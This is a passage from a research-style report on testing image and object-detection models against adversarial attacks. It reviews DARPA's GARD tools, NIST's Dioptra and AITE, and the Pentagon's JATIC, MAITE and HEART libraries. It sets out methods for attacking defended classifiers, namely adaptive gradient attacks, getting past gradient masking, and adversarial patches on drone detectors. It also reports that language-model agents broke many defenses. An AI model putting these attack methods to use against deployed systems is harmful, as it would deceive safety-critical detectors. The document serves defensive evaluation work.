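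Two of the 11 defenses, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, meaning they have proofs that cover every patch within stated limits, however cleverly it is designed. Against a single T-SEA patch on Faster R-CNN, ObjectSeeker scored 71.5, SAC 67.4 and the best uncertified defense, NutNet, 86.1. Certification came with some loss of performance in that test, but a new attack could lower NutNet's score. The proofs' usefulness also depends on their limits. ObjectSeeker must be told how many patches there may be and how large they are, and the computation it needs rises exponentially with the number of patches.

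### Practicing on defenses that are already broken

GARD tried to teach the skill of breaking defenses. The toolkit that DARPA released in December 2021 includes a Google Research self-study course that Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin wrote in 2020. DARPA calls the course's exercises "test dummies". Each one is a defense based on a common idea, with a known flaw, and the student has to find an attack that exposes the flaw.

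Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, describe the usual procedure for such an attack in four steps:

1. Get the defended model to run and return its scores for an image.
2. Make it possible to calculate a gradient through the whole model, defense included.
3. Take one step along the gradient to check that it points somewhere useful.
4. Repeat the step many times, as PGD does.

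A made-up example shows where an evaluation of a defense can go wrong. A classifier takes four pixels with values of 0.56, 0.67, 0.43 and 0.54. It adds the first two, subtracts the last two and labels the image "tank" if the result is above 0.2. The defense first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, which is meant to remove small changes. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.04.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Result | Answer |
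|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.26 | Tank |
| Original, rounded | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Tank |
| Attacked | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.10 | Not a tank |
| Attacked, rounded | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | Not a tank |

An evaluator who runs PGD on this classifier gets a gradient of zero for every pixel, because a pixel of 0.56 still rounds to 0.6 after a tiny change. The attack makes no progress, and the evaluator reports that the defense held. The second step of the procedure should reveal the mistake. If the evaluator leaves the rounding in place but ignores it when calculating the gradient, the gradient is +1 for the first two pixels and −1 for the others. Lowering the first two by 0.04 and raising the others by the same amount changes the classifier's answer. The rounding even helps the attacker here, because all four pixels cross a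 rounding boundary, which turns a change of 0.16 in the result into one of 0.4.

*AutoAdvExBench* tested whether language models could do this work by giving each model tools for writing and running code and having it attack 24 exercises from the course. The results also show how much a robustness score depends on who does the testing. The table gives the accuracy remaining after each model's attack on four of the exercises. A dash means no result.

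| Exercise | No attack | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.7% | 0.3% | – | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 92.3% | 91.8% | 91.9% | 0.2% | 92.3% |
| 22 | 84.6% | – | 82.7% | 4.1% | – |
| 10 | 80.0% | – | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Three of the four evaluators would have reported a nearly perfect defense for exercise 17, but the fourth cut its accuracy to 0.2%. Exercise 10 withstood every attack in the table, but it too is a dummy, so its 80% score reflects only the attackers' weakness. Evaluators seldom know beforehand that a defense is a dummy. With a new defense, they can't tell whether an unchanged score means that the defense works or that they have missed something.

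On 20 of the 24 exercises, at least one of the models' attacks cut accuracy by more than half. The other four form two pairs, each with matching accuracy on unaltered images, so they may be two defenses, each implemented twice.

Defenses in their developers' original code were much harder to attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises, but the best result on 51 implementations from research projects was 11, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model got 31 of the 51 to run in the required form and could calculate gradients through 22. Its one-step attack worked on 13. A student who finishes Google's course has therefore learned to recognize the flaws but has had little practice finding them in someone else's code, as anyone testing a contractor's model would have to do.

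### The objection from *Ares*

ART and Armory supply published attacks. In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) object that such libraries, including ART, model a static attacker, who does not respond to what the defender does, and a static defender, who does not notice that an attack is under way. They argue that the resulting scores are misleading and a poor guide to how effective a defense would be in the real world. The Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory supported the work, and one of the researchers was Kevin Eykholt, who had led the stop-sign experiment.

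The scores can mislead in either direction. A fixed attack makes a defense look too strong if a real attacker would study the defense and adapt. *Ares* also objects that researchers usually give the attacker complete knowledge of the model, which in practice only an insider would have. Tests that do this may make a fielded system look too weak, especially if its operators could spot a stream of suspicious queries and cut the attacker off.

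*Ares* tests defenses in a game where the attacker and defender take turns, and either can follow a fixed policy, act at random or learn from experience. The game can measure the number of rounds until the defense fails as well as the share of inputs that survive. The number of rounds may be more practical for a military user, since a defense that only slows an attacker could still hold for long enough.

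In the published experiments, the defender kept several image classifiers and picked one at random to answer each query. This approach, called a moving target defense, is meant to prevent an attacker from tuning an attack to a single fixed model. The attacker received the gradient of whichever model had answered and took one PGD step per round, for up to 20 rounds.

| Models the defender chose from | Average rounds until the attack succeeded |
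|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 2.3 |
| One adversarially trained model | 8.4 |
| Both of these | 5.7 |
| Three adversarially trained models of different designs | 9.7 |

Switching among models helped very little, and adding an ordinary model to an adversarially trained one made the defense fail sooner. Ahmed and colleagues traced this to the models' gradients. The gradients of two models with different designs pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions, 0 means unrelated), so an attack step that hurt one model tended to hurt the other. They measured this on a single image in each experiment, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

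The table averages the number of rounds over successful attacks only, so a defense that stopped half of all attacks could have the same average as one that stopped none. The adversarially trained model in the second row classified 51.6% of the images correctly in an ordinary ten-step PGD test, which its average number of rounds doesn't reflect.

The experiments also fall short of the dynamic contest that *Ares* calls for. The defender chose models at random by a fixed rule, and the attacker only ran PGD, using ART's code. Ahmed and colleagues describe attack libraries as complementary to their framework, and their results show that ART's attacks can serve as moves in a more realistic game. *Ares* is therefore a better argument for extending the libraries than for abandoning them.

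Armory's supporters can fairly argue that it saves attackers setup time, which they can spend studying the defense instead. Anyone who wants to adapt an attack to a defense must first get the defense running. Carlini and colleagues began their benchmark with 211 papers that had public code, but after a few hours' work on each, they could reproduce the defenses from only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, which Armory's containers and configuration files address.

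A testbed doesn't supply skilled evaluators, however. In DARPA's release announcement, Bruce Draper said that trust in a system often comes from knowing that someone skilled has tested it with the right tools and data, and he called the GARD repository a starting point. SAC's history fits that description. Its developers used an Armory model, published their code and ran a serious adaptive attack. Outsiders then found the weaknesses, as Draper had hoped, but it took until 2023 for natural-looking patches to get past SAC and until 2025 for a broad comparison to report that adaptive attacks bypassed it easily. Zheng and colleagues built their own benchmark for that comparison.

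Automation could shorten that delay. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. The newest of those models date from early 2025, and current ones would probably break far more than 11 of the 51 research defenses. If a testbed ran an AI attacker against each new defense, in addition to its fixed list of attacks, much of the objection in *Ares* would no longer apply. Evaluators still couldn't treat a failed attack as proof of robustness, because in exercise 10 several attackers failed against a defense that was already broken.

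### The missing program scores

DARPA set numerical targets for each phase, but its program summary and 2021 release announcement describe the tools and don't give a DFOM or DIBD for any team's defense.

Armory's documentation groups its test configurations by evaluation round, so outsiders can see much of what the evaluators set up, but its published results are for baseline defenses. In Armory's speech recognition results, for example, MP3 compression raised the error rate from 27% to 36% under one attack and from 46% to 53% under PGD. MP3 compression was a poor baseline, and these figures don't show how much better the GARD teams did.

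For SAC, at least, a reader can calculate a DFOM from the developers' paper. Across its six adaptive tests on COCO and xView, the values run from 0.75 to 0.86, above the second-phase target of 0.7 but below the final target of 0.95. The best value when the attacker ignored the defense was 0.90, also below the final target. An official score would have depended on the Government Evaluator's choice of attack, and the adaptive attacks of 2025 would presumably have produced a much lower score.

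## NIST's Dioptra, 2021 to 2026

DARPA needed a testbed to find out which research teams had the best defenses. NIST, a measurement agency, built Dioptra so that anyone who develops, buys or audits an AI model could test it and keep a proper record of the test. The *Motivation* section of Dioptra's documentation gives the number of possible tests as a reason for building the platform. A defense that works against one attack may fail against another, or on a different model or dataset. Ten attacks, ten defenses, five models and four datasets make 2,000 combinations. Earlier studies had mostly covered a narrow range of conditions, so NIST wanted software that let researchers change one component at a time and track every run.

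The download page for NIST's Dioptra lists the testbed's intended uses. Developers can test a model while they build it, buyers during acquisition, and auditors for compliance. The list also includes research, public competitions and red teaming.

### From a taxonomy to version 1.1.0

NIST (2019) laid the groundwork for Dioptra with a draft taxonomy that sorted attacks on machine learning into evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. Oracle attacks extract information about a model or its training data, so they include the attacks that ART separates into extraction and inference.

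The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), where NIST works with private companies on security, then built the testbed. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular platform for testing attacks and defenses, and includes tutorials and installation instructions. In July 2022, Harold Booth of NIST showed the first version to a federal advisory board on security and privacy, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems*. NIST expected researchers, analysts and developers to use it first, and thought customers might eventually use it to check a product's assessment.

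The public code was still a pre-release, and NIST warned users that it lacked the functions needed for robust security inside a large organization. The early work concentrated on attacks, but NCCoE said in announcing a Dioptra webinar that users could easily add measurements of other qualities that make a model trustworthy.

NIST released Dioptra 1.0.0 on July 26, 2024, 270 days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the agency to help with model testing. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that the main additions were a web interface, user authentication and provenance tracking, which records where every element of an experiment came from. Of these, provenance tracking matters most for repeating a test, and the pre-release version did not have it.

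NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform*, the official record of the 2024 release, lists 15 authors. Eleven of them worked for MITRE, which had also contributed to Armory.

The current version is 1.1.0, and NIST says development is continuing. Some of it is slow. In July 2024 the agency said that access controls, which determine who may see or change what, were "coming soon", and it still says so for version 1.1.0. NIST's *Plugins*, the current guide to writing code for the platform, still has bracketed placeholders in place of two explanations.

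### One experiment, step by step

Dioptra runs Python code that its users write or import. NIST's introductory tutorials use random numbers instead of an attack on a model, but the procedure is the same for both. The main example comes from NIST's *Building a Multi-Step Workflow*:

1. **Write the functions.** The user writes four short Python functions. One draws random numbers, one adds noise to them, one transforms the result, and one logs its average, spread, minimum and maximum. A line above each function registers it as a task that Dioptra can run. The file containing them is part of a plugin, Dioptra's name for a package of code.
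2. **Declare the types.** Every input and output has a type, such as a whole number, a piece of text or an array of numbers.
3. **Write the workflow.** In a text file, the user lists the tasks and connects them. The noise task, for example, takes `$draw_samples.output` as its input, which is whatever the first task produced. The user fixes some values in the file and leaves four open: the sample size, mean, variance and transformation. Dioptra calls the finished workflow an entrypoint.
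4. **Check it.** Before anything runs, Dioptra checks that the connections are valid and that the types match.
5. **Start a job.** The user adds the entrypoint to an experiment, which is a folder for related runs, and fills in the open values. In the tutorial these are 1,000 numbers with a mean of −5 and a variance of 10, and the transformation is squaring.
6. **Wait for a worker.** The job joins a queue. A worker, which is a container with the necessary software, takes the job and runs it. Dioptra comes with one worker for TensorFlow and one for PyTorch, and users can build others.

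The type check catches simple mistakes early. In NIST's *Adding Inputs and Outputs*, the user creates a type called NumpyArray, but Dioptra derives the name np_ndarray from the function's code. The user has to correct the mismatch before saving the plugin.

The same tutorial shows why it is useful to let the user set some values for each run. The user runs one workflow twice, changing only the size of the sample drawn from a distribution with a mean of 10. The average is 10.2565 with 100 numbers and 10.0200 with 10,000. A tester could vary an attack's number of steps in the same way and have a separate record of each run.

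The log of the longer example gives these results:

| After this step | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1,000 numbers | −5.1519 | 3.0888 | −17.3311 | 4.6957 |
| Add noise | −5.3038 | 6.1775 | −29.6621 | 14.3913 |
| Square | 66.2917 | 89.4162 | 0.0002 | 879.8407 |

This experiment has a flaw. The noise has a variance of 10, the same as the original numbers. If the noise were independent of them, the standard deviation after the second step would be about √(10 + 10), or 4.47. The logged value is 6.1775, double the original standard deviation.

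The cause is the random seed. The workflow file sets it to 0 for both the drawing and the noise, so the program generates the same 1,000 random values twice. If a number is d away from −5, the noise added to it is also d:

(−5 + d) + d = −5 + 2d

Every number moves to twice its original distance from −5. The squared mean is 25 and the variance should be 20, so the average after squaring should be about 45, but the tutorial's result is 66.

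This is harmless in a lesson about connecting tasks, but in a robustness test, noise that copies the variation in the data could badly distort the score. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, because anyone who ran the same file would get 66.2917 again. A reader can find the mistake because the file lists both seeds, which is a good reason to keep complete records and review them.

### Stored results and the record of their origin

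A job can save its output as an artifact, a stored file that later jobs can use. In NIST's *Saving Artifacts*, the user writes code to convert the final array to a file and back. Dioptra puts the file in its storage and the file's address in its database. According to NIST's *Artifacts*, Dioptra also links the file to the exact version of the code that saved it and uses that version to load it.

Dioptra takes a snapshot of a plugin, workflow or other component each time somebody changes it. In an example from NIST's *Using Saved Artifacts*, the user adds a chart-saving function to an existing plugin, then loads a stored array into a new workflow that rescales it in three ways and plots the results. The older workflow still refers to the earlier snapshot of the plugin, so Dioptra marks that plugin as out of date and lets the user choose whether to update it. Without snapshots, the change might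 have silently altered the older workflow's behavior the next time someone ran it.

Several Dioptra workers can listen to one queue, and any of them can take the next job, according to NIST's *Queues and Workers*. If the workers contain different versions of PyTorch, two runs of the same workflow may give slightly different scores. A tester who expects to repeat a job years later should therefore keep the worker's container as well as the Dioptra record, just as anyone repeating a GARD test needs the old Armory container.

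### What changes when the experiment is an attack

NIST's *Workflow Architecture* outlines how the same components would work in an adversarial test. One workflow prepares the data, trains a model and saves it. Another loads a dataset, runs an attack and saves the altered data.

A tester could get the four scores behind DFOM and DIBD from such jobs. Stored artifacts also allow a shortcut, in which the tester attacks the undefended model once, saves the images, and runs every defense on them. This is quick and easy to repeat, but the attack doesn't account for any defense, which is why JPEG compression looked much better on xView than it was. An adaptive test needs a new attack on each defended model.

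Dioptra's type check would not catch the shortcut of using stale attack images instead of fresh ones, because both have the same type. The check flags mismatched types. NIST's *Entrypoints* gives the example of text supplied to a task that expects a table of data.

### Dioptra and Armory compared

| | Armory | Dioptra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ready-made, from Armory or ART | The user's own Python code, which can call an existing library |
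| Threat model | Part of each supplied scenario | Chosen by the user |
| Model and data | Supplied with many scenarios, or the user's own | The user's own |
| Record of a run | Configuration, software version, scores and, if wanted, the result for each input | Snapshots of code and workflow, settings, saved outputs and whatever numbers the user logs |
| Sharing | Pass on the configuration file and name the container | Work in the same installation, or import the components into another |
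| Control | Mainly the command line | Web interface, Python or other programs |

The rewritten version of Armory, GARD's testbed, is still designed mainly for users who bring a model and data and take the attack from Armory's own collection or from ART. Dioptra's users have more to set up themselves, but they can avoid much of that work by installing ART in a worker and calling its attacks from a plugin. ART would then supply the attack, and Dioptra would keep the history of the test.

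Dioptra has no fixed scenarios, which makes results harder to compare. Two laboratories could both use it and choose different datasets, perturbation budgets and numbers of steps. Their scores would be as hard to compare as those in the nine papers from 2018, although a reader could at least see why. Armory's scenarios avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task. Dioptra's flexibility may be more useful to a buyer whose system resembles none of those scenarios, provided someone on the buyer's staff can write the test.

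Armory and Dioptra also suit different ways of sharing work. An Armory user can publish a small text file that anyone with the right container can run. NIST designed Dioptra so that many people could share one installation and reuse each other's code and results. NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation* also explains how to distribute plugins and import components elsewhere, so a separate laboratory can rebuild an experiment.

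Sharing can be a problem as well as a benefit in acquisition. According to NIST's *Dioptra Components*, permissions depend on groups of users, and there is currently only one group, named "public". An agency testing models from two competing contractors would probably need a separate installation for each to keep them from seeing each other's models. It would probably also need a separate installation for a red team that should see the model but not the other testers' results.

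### No test and no pass mark

In Dioptra, a metric is any number that a user attaches to a step of a job, such as accuracy under attack or the time the step took. The user decides which numbers to log and what values are good enough.

According to Nextgov, NIST recommended in 2022 that testers state their assumptions about threats and deployment, work out which attacks are relevant, build the experiments and combine their results, and identify metrics for the most important risks. Most of this work happens outside the software. NIST also suggested asking whether the product needed machine learning.

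Suppose an agency receives a Dioptra record showing that a contractor ran the PGD attack for 20 steps and that the model classified 60% of the altered images correctly. The agency can check the code, the data and the limit on how much each pixel could change. It still has to decide whether 20 steps were enough, whether a real enemy would use PGD, and whether 60% is acceptable for the job. NIST presents Dioptra as support for the "Measure" part of its AI Risk Management Framework, but a contractor has to reach a particular score only if a contract or test plan sets one.

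NIST has since begun work on the earlier decisions. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST asked for comments on a draft called the TEVV-Athlon Framework. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own aims, rather than a single test for everyone. The method could help a Dioptra user decide what to run, but the organization would still have to choose its aims.

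### Intended users and actual ones

NIST mostly describes who might use Dioptra. The download page introduces its list of uses, including acquisition, with the words "We envision" and names no agency or company that has tested a model with the software. The 2024 record has the same list.

The NIST spokesperson told SC Media that user feedback had helped shape the software, which is indirect evidence that people outside the development team had tried the pre-release version. SC Media also reports that NIST officially tested Dioptra on an Nvidia server with four graphics processors, but this was a check that the platform worked, not a case of an agency using it to judge a model.

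NIST could meet the executive order's requirement to help with model testing by releasing Dioptra, whether or not anyone installed it, so meeting the requirement does not count as adoption. Because Dioptra is free and can run on a single computer, an organization could use it without telling NIST, so the lack of named users does not show that nobody uses it. A published evaluation that identified the model, the attack, the Dioptra version and the decision that followed would be better evidence of use.

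### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program that comes with its own tests and scores models on data their developers have never seen. In its overview and road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider submits an unpublished dataset and a task, and learns how leading models perform. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

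The evaluation period began in August 2026, according to the schedule in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The program started with three tasks, each of which gives the model text and an image and asks for an answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists them:

| Task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading measurements of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
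| Checking variants in the human genome from images | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A detection cost function combines missed events and false alarms. In its usual form, it is:

cost = C_miss · P_miss · P_event + C_false · P_false · (1 − P_event)

The C terms are the costs of each kind of error, P_miss and P_false are the model's rates of making them, and P_event is how common real events are. Suppose a miss has a cost of 10, a false alarm has a cost of 1, and one image in 100 shows an event. A model that misses 20% of events and raises false alarms on 5% of images without events has a cost of 0.07. A model that misses 10% of events but raises false alarms on 10% of images without events has a higher cost, 0.11, because images without events are much more common.

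The samples are far larger than the 20-image tests in many of Armory's baseline tables. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 independent trials and 6.7 points on 20. NIST also plans to publish a measure of uncertainty with every score.

Developers may train a model on a public dataset, deliberately or by accident, which can inflate the model's score on that dataset. Keeping the data secret prevents this, but it also means outsiders can't inspect the images for errors or rerun the test, so they have to trust NIST. GARD's data is public, so anyone can check it.

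None of the three tasks involves an attacker, so AITE currently measures benign performance and does not measure robustness to deception. AITE and Dioptra appear to be separate systems. NIST does not mention Dioptra in the road map, the overview or the program's FAQ. Dioptra began at the agency's cybersecurity center, while the Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs AITE.

A government buyer with sensitive images could still use AITE by submitting them as a data provider and finding out how several models perform on its own task, without running the tests itself. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified material. The road map, however, lists adequate security for operational data of that kind as a goal for the finished program. NIST also publishes the results and the names of the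 organizations that submit models, which some defense contractors may not want.

The program was very small at launch, with results from only one example model. NIST plans to add tests and models a few at a time and eventually have hundreds of tests, but it has set no dates for the later phases. It warns readers not to expect scores on the current tasks to carry over to new data, and says that a good result is not an endorsement.

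A data provider could submit images that already contain adversarial patches. The test would then have the same limitation as APRICOT, because the attacker would have designed the patches before seeing the model or its defense. For an adaptive test, NIST would have to let an attacker work on each submitted model, and the road map includes no plan to do so.

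## Transfer to the Pentagon's AI office, 2023 to 2026

GARD's tools could reach military testers only if another part of the Pentagon adopted them. The obvious candidate was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon formed in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said of GARD, "Some of those tools and capabilities have been provided to CDAO." According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, when it planned to wind the program down, and nothing for fiscal 2025.

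Turek expected CDAO to adapt the tools to military needs and pass them to the rest of the department. The Pentagon calls this kind of handover a transition, but the word can mean that an office has received code, that someone is maintaining it, or that program offices are using it to test AI systems. Turek's statement is evidence only that CDAO received the code.

### Shared test tools for the military

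The tools went to CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program that supplies software for testing AI models. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a February 2024 slide deck, reports a survey which found that military programs were already paying for their own test tools but still wanted shared ones. CDAO thought that the military's AI testers lacked experience, that tools were hard to move between missions and computer systems, and that too few tools reproduced realistic operating conditions. *CDAO JATIC*, by the JATIC contractor Kitware, similarly describes military programs building separate tools that might not work together.

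CDAO divides AI testing into four parts: the model by itself, the model inside a larger system, the way people work with the system, and the system's performance in representative missions against realistic adversaries. JATIC covers only the first. CDAO reasoned that the same tools for testing models could serve many missions, while the other three parts require more knowledge of the particular field. It started with image classification and object detection.

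This limits what testers can learn about deception from JATIC. They can use its tools to measure how much an adversarial patch lowers a detector's mAP. To find out whether the patch would make a drone lose track of a truck, they would have to test the whole system, including the camera, the tracking software and an operator who might notice that something is wrong.

ART and Armory are two of the 11 tools in the slides. Most of the others deal with ordinary problems, such as finding wrong labels in a dataset or simulating a sensor's effects on an image. The list confirms that JATIC had adopted GARD's main test software before Turek spoke. SAC and the other defenses that GARD's research teams wrote don't appear by name, although ART includes a collection of defenses.

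### MAITE, the common interface

Tools from so many developers are more useful if they can exchange data. *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation*, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center, explains the problem. A tester may want to run one team's model on another team's dataset, alter the images with a third tool and score the results with a fourth. This is usually possible, but the code needed to translate between the tools takes time to write and breaks easily.

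MAITE is a set of definitions that removes most of this work. It covers five kinds of component:

- A **dataset** supplies individual items, each with an input, the correct answer and some background information.
- A **data loader** groups the items into batches.
- An **augmentation** takes a batch and returns an altered one.
- A **model** takes a batch of inputs and returns its predictions.
- A **metric** compares the predictions with the correct answers.

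MAITE treats an attack as an augmentation, just as it does a program that blurs images. A component is compatible if it has the functions MAITE requires, with the right names and input and output types, even if the developer didn't build it on MAITE's own code. A type checker can confirm that the functions match before the test runs.

The type checker can't confirm that the data mean what they should, so a dataset with wrong answers passes if the answers are in the right format. MAITE also doesn't standardize how to assemble a whole test, so it has no central record of what the tester did. MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists reproducibility as a goal and acknowledges this gap in a footnote. A tester who wants a history like the one Dioptra keeps needs another tool.

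### Armory becomes a Python library

Two Six, which publishes code under the name Two Six Labs, copied the GARD version of Armory into JATIC in 2023 and started rewriting it. The company first kept the new version on a closed server because CDAO had not decided how JATIC should handle open-source software. Its *Armory open-source strategy* told JATIC's leaders that the two versions had diverged radically and proposed that the new one publicly replace the old one by the end of the year.

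The new version became armory-library. Its release numbers give the year and month, so version 23.12 came out in December 2023. Two Six planned to treat the public copy on GitHub as the master copy and have JATIC's server fetch changes from it about once a minute, so that military users would get the same code as everyone else. Only Two Six employees could approve changes. Armory's license lets CDAO maintain its own version, but the office would have to find people to do it.

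A user of armory-library writes a Python program that supplies a model and dataset and chooses an attack, instead of running a configuration file in a container. The library can score the model on unaltered inputs, under attack, and under attack with a defense, so a tester can still calculate a DFOM. It also records settings and scores in MLflow, a common program for tracking experiments, according to Two Six Labs' *armory-library* (2023).

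Two Six left much of what GARD had funded out of the new library. The developers' description in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* covers evasion attacks and lists poisoning as planned for future releases. The library's guide lists support for image classification and object detection, while the original Armory could also test speech recognition and video tracking. The narrower range matches JATIC's first focus, so it was probably a sensible use of a small team's time, but anyone who needs to test for poisoned training data still has to use the old testbed or use ART directly.

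The rewrite also made exact repetition harder in one respect, because without a container each user has to install the right software. The library's requirements, as listed on Ecosyste.ms, fix ART at version 1.15.1, which is older than the 1.16 in the original Armory's October 2023 release, but allow any version of PyTorch from 2.0 onward. To repeat a result exactly, a tester would need the full list of installed software as well as the program.

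### HEART keeps a selection of ART

IBM built a smaller library, the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART), on top of ART, which it left unchanged. IBM's *Introduction to HEART* describes HEART as a curated subset of ART for military uses. IBM sorts the attack methods by whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make to the image, and whether they need full access to the model.

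HEART keeps PGD, adversarial patches, several other evasion attacks, and defenses such as JPEG compression. It adds the MAITE interface, background data about each attack, step-by-step guides, and an application for people who don't want to write much code. It leaves out whole families of attack. The documentation's table of contents in IBM's *Legal* lists a package for evasion attacks but none for poisoning, extraction or inference. HEART also handles only images, while ART's patch attacks work on video too, according to IBM's *Patch Attack*.

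HEART itself contains little code. Version 0.4.4 is a 33-kilobyte download on the page for IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*, and the tutorials import attacks directly from ART before wrapping them in a HEART class. A tester can therefore still use the parts of ART that IBM left out of HEART, but without HEART's guides and perhaps without a ready-made connection to MAITE.

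MAITE's shared interface saved testers work, but IBM had to update HEART as the interface changed. To adopt MAITE 0.5.0 in July 2024, IBM reworked HEART's core library, example notebooks and application. It adapted HEART to MAITE 0.6.0 in August and to 0.7.0 in January 2025, according to the release notes in Safety's *Heart-library* and the dates in piwheels' *heart-library*. Over the same period, it added the mAP metric, a black-box patch attack and support for more object detectors.

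| | Original Armory | armory-library | HEART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | GARD research teams | Machine-learning engineers | Military testers |
| How to run it | Configuration file, usually in a container | Python program | Python program or low-code application |
| Attacks | Evasion and poisoning | Evasion | Evasion |
| Data | Images, video and sound | Images | Images |

### Testing a drone's object detector with HEART

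IBM's *DoD Tutorial* (DoD here stands for Drone Object Detection) follows Amelia, a fictional test engineer who wants to know whether an attacker could fool a drone's detector. She takes five photographs from VisDrone, a public collection of drone images, and resizes each to 800 by 800 pixels. Her detector is DETR, a published model that recognizes everyday objects such as cars and people. Before attacking it, she measures a perfect mean average precision (mAP) of 1.0.

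That score is almost useless as a measure of the detector's accuracy. The code runs the detector on the five images, keeps the boxes in which it has more than 90% confidence, and scores the detector against those boxes instead of correct answers supplied by people. A model that missed half the vehicles would also get 1.0. The object types in the results include skis, a snowboard and a cell phone, which are almost certainly mistakes in photographs taken from a drone. MAITE's type check can't catch the use of a model's guesses as correct answers, because both have the same format.

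In the second step, Amelia attacks the detector with PGD, which she lets change each pixel value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. She gives the attack to MAITE's evaluation function as an augmentation, along with the detector, the images and the metric. The function alters each batch of images, runs the detector on them and calculates mAP, which falls to 0.085. According to IBM, the detector misses many objects in the second photograph and labels signs and trucks as snowboards.

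The attack was weak because its settings allow only one step of 0.01. It used a third of the permitted change and never recalculated the gradient, so it was closer to the one-step attack on the panda than to ordinary PGD. The undefended detector did so badly that a stronger attack would hardly change the conclusion about it. The attack's weakness matters more in the next stage, testing a defense, because a defense that removes very small changes may fail against larger ones.

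Amelia then adds JPEG compression and runs the evaluation again. IBM reports that mAP rises from 0.085 to 0.274. At face value, the defense restores about a fifth of the loss:

DFOM = (0.274 − 0.085) / (1 − 0.085) = 0.21

But the code had changed the reference answers between the two measurements. After the first attack, it runs the undefended detector on the altered images to draw pictures of the results and saves the new boxes under the same name as the old ones. If a user runs the code in the order printed, the second evaluation uses these boxes as the correct answers.

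| Test | Model | Boxes treated as correct | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Undefended | Undefended model's output on the original images | 1.0 |
| PGD | Undefended | The same | 0.085 |
| PGD | With JPEG compression | Undefended model's output on the attacked images | 0.274 |

The last two scores therefore can't be compared. If the attacked detector was confident that a truck was a snowboard, a defense that corrected the mistake would score lower. The compression may well have helped, as the pictures in the tutorial suggest, but the score of 0.274 doesn't measure how much.

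The attack also didn't account for the compression. IBM notes that Amelia should ideally attack the complete defended model, but that gradients don't pass back through the compression. Armory's developers had the same problem, even though Shin and Song had published a way around it in 2017. MAITE's evaluation function accepts the defended detector with an attack built on the undefended one because it treats the attack as an ordinary augmentation and doesn't check which model the attacker used.

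Finally, Amelia tries a patch, a circle 50 pixels wide near the top left corner of one image. IBM calls this an adaptive attack because she picks it knowing that JPEG compression weakens a strong pattern in one place less than faint changes across the whole image. That is a reasonable way to choose an attack, but the code computes the patch on the undefended detector. As printed, the code never runs either detector on the patched image and draws the boxes from the original image, so it can't show whether the patch works despite the compression.

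IBM's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks* runs the detector on the patched image and warns that a patch can work simply by covering an object, whatever pattern is on it. A tester can check for this by comparing the patch's result with that of a random pattern of the same size, as Hartnett and colleagues did before their desert test.

IBM used five images to save computing time, and the tutorial shows how to connect the parts, not how to evaluate a real drone. But CDAO wants testers without AI expertise to do most of this work, and they are the most likely to copy the code and put in their own model and data. A tester can easily fix most of the flaws by using labels supplied by people, keeping them separate from the model's predictions, and running the attack for more steps, but attacking the compression properly takes more skill.

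### Contracts and maintenance through 2026

Two Six Labs' *Armory-library* acknowledges support from both DARPA and JATIC. The JATIC money came through Army contract W519TC2392035. IBM's contract for HEART, which IBM's *HEART-library Documentation* attributes to CDAO, has almost the same number, W519TC-23-9-2037. The 23 in both numbers stands for fiscal 2023, so the Pentagon was paying to adapt the two tools before GARD ended.

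The acknowledgments don't give the value of either contract, but an award to another JATIC contractor gives a rough idea of the scale. Kitware (2024) announced $2.2 million for the program's second phase, which the company describes elsewhere as one year of work. Kitware was to continue developing two toolkits, one for explaining a model's decisions and one for testing models against natural changes in images.

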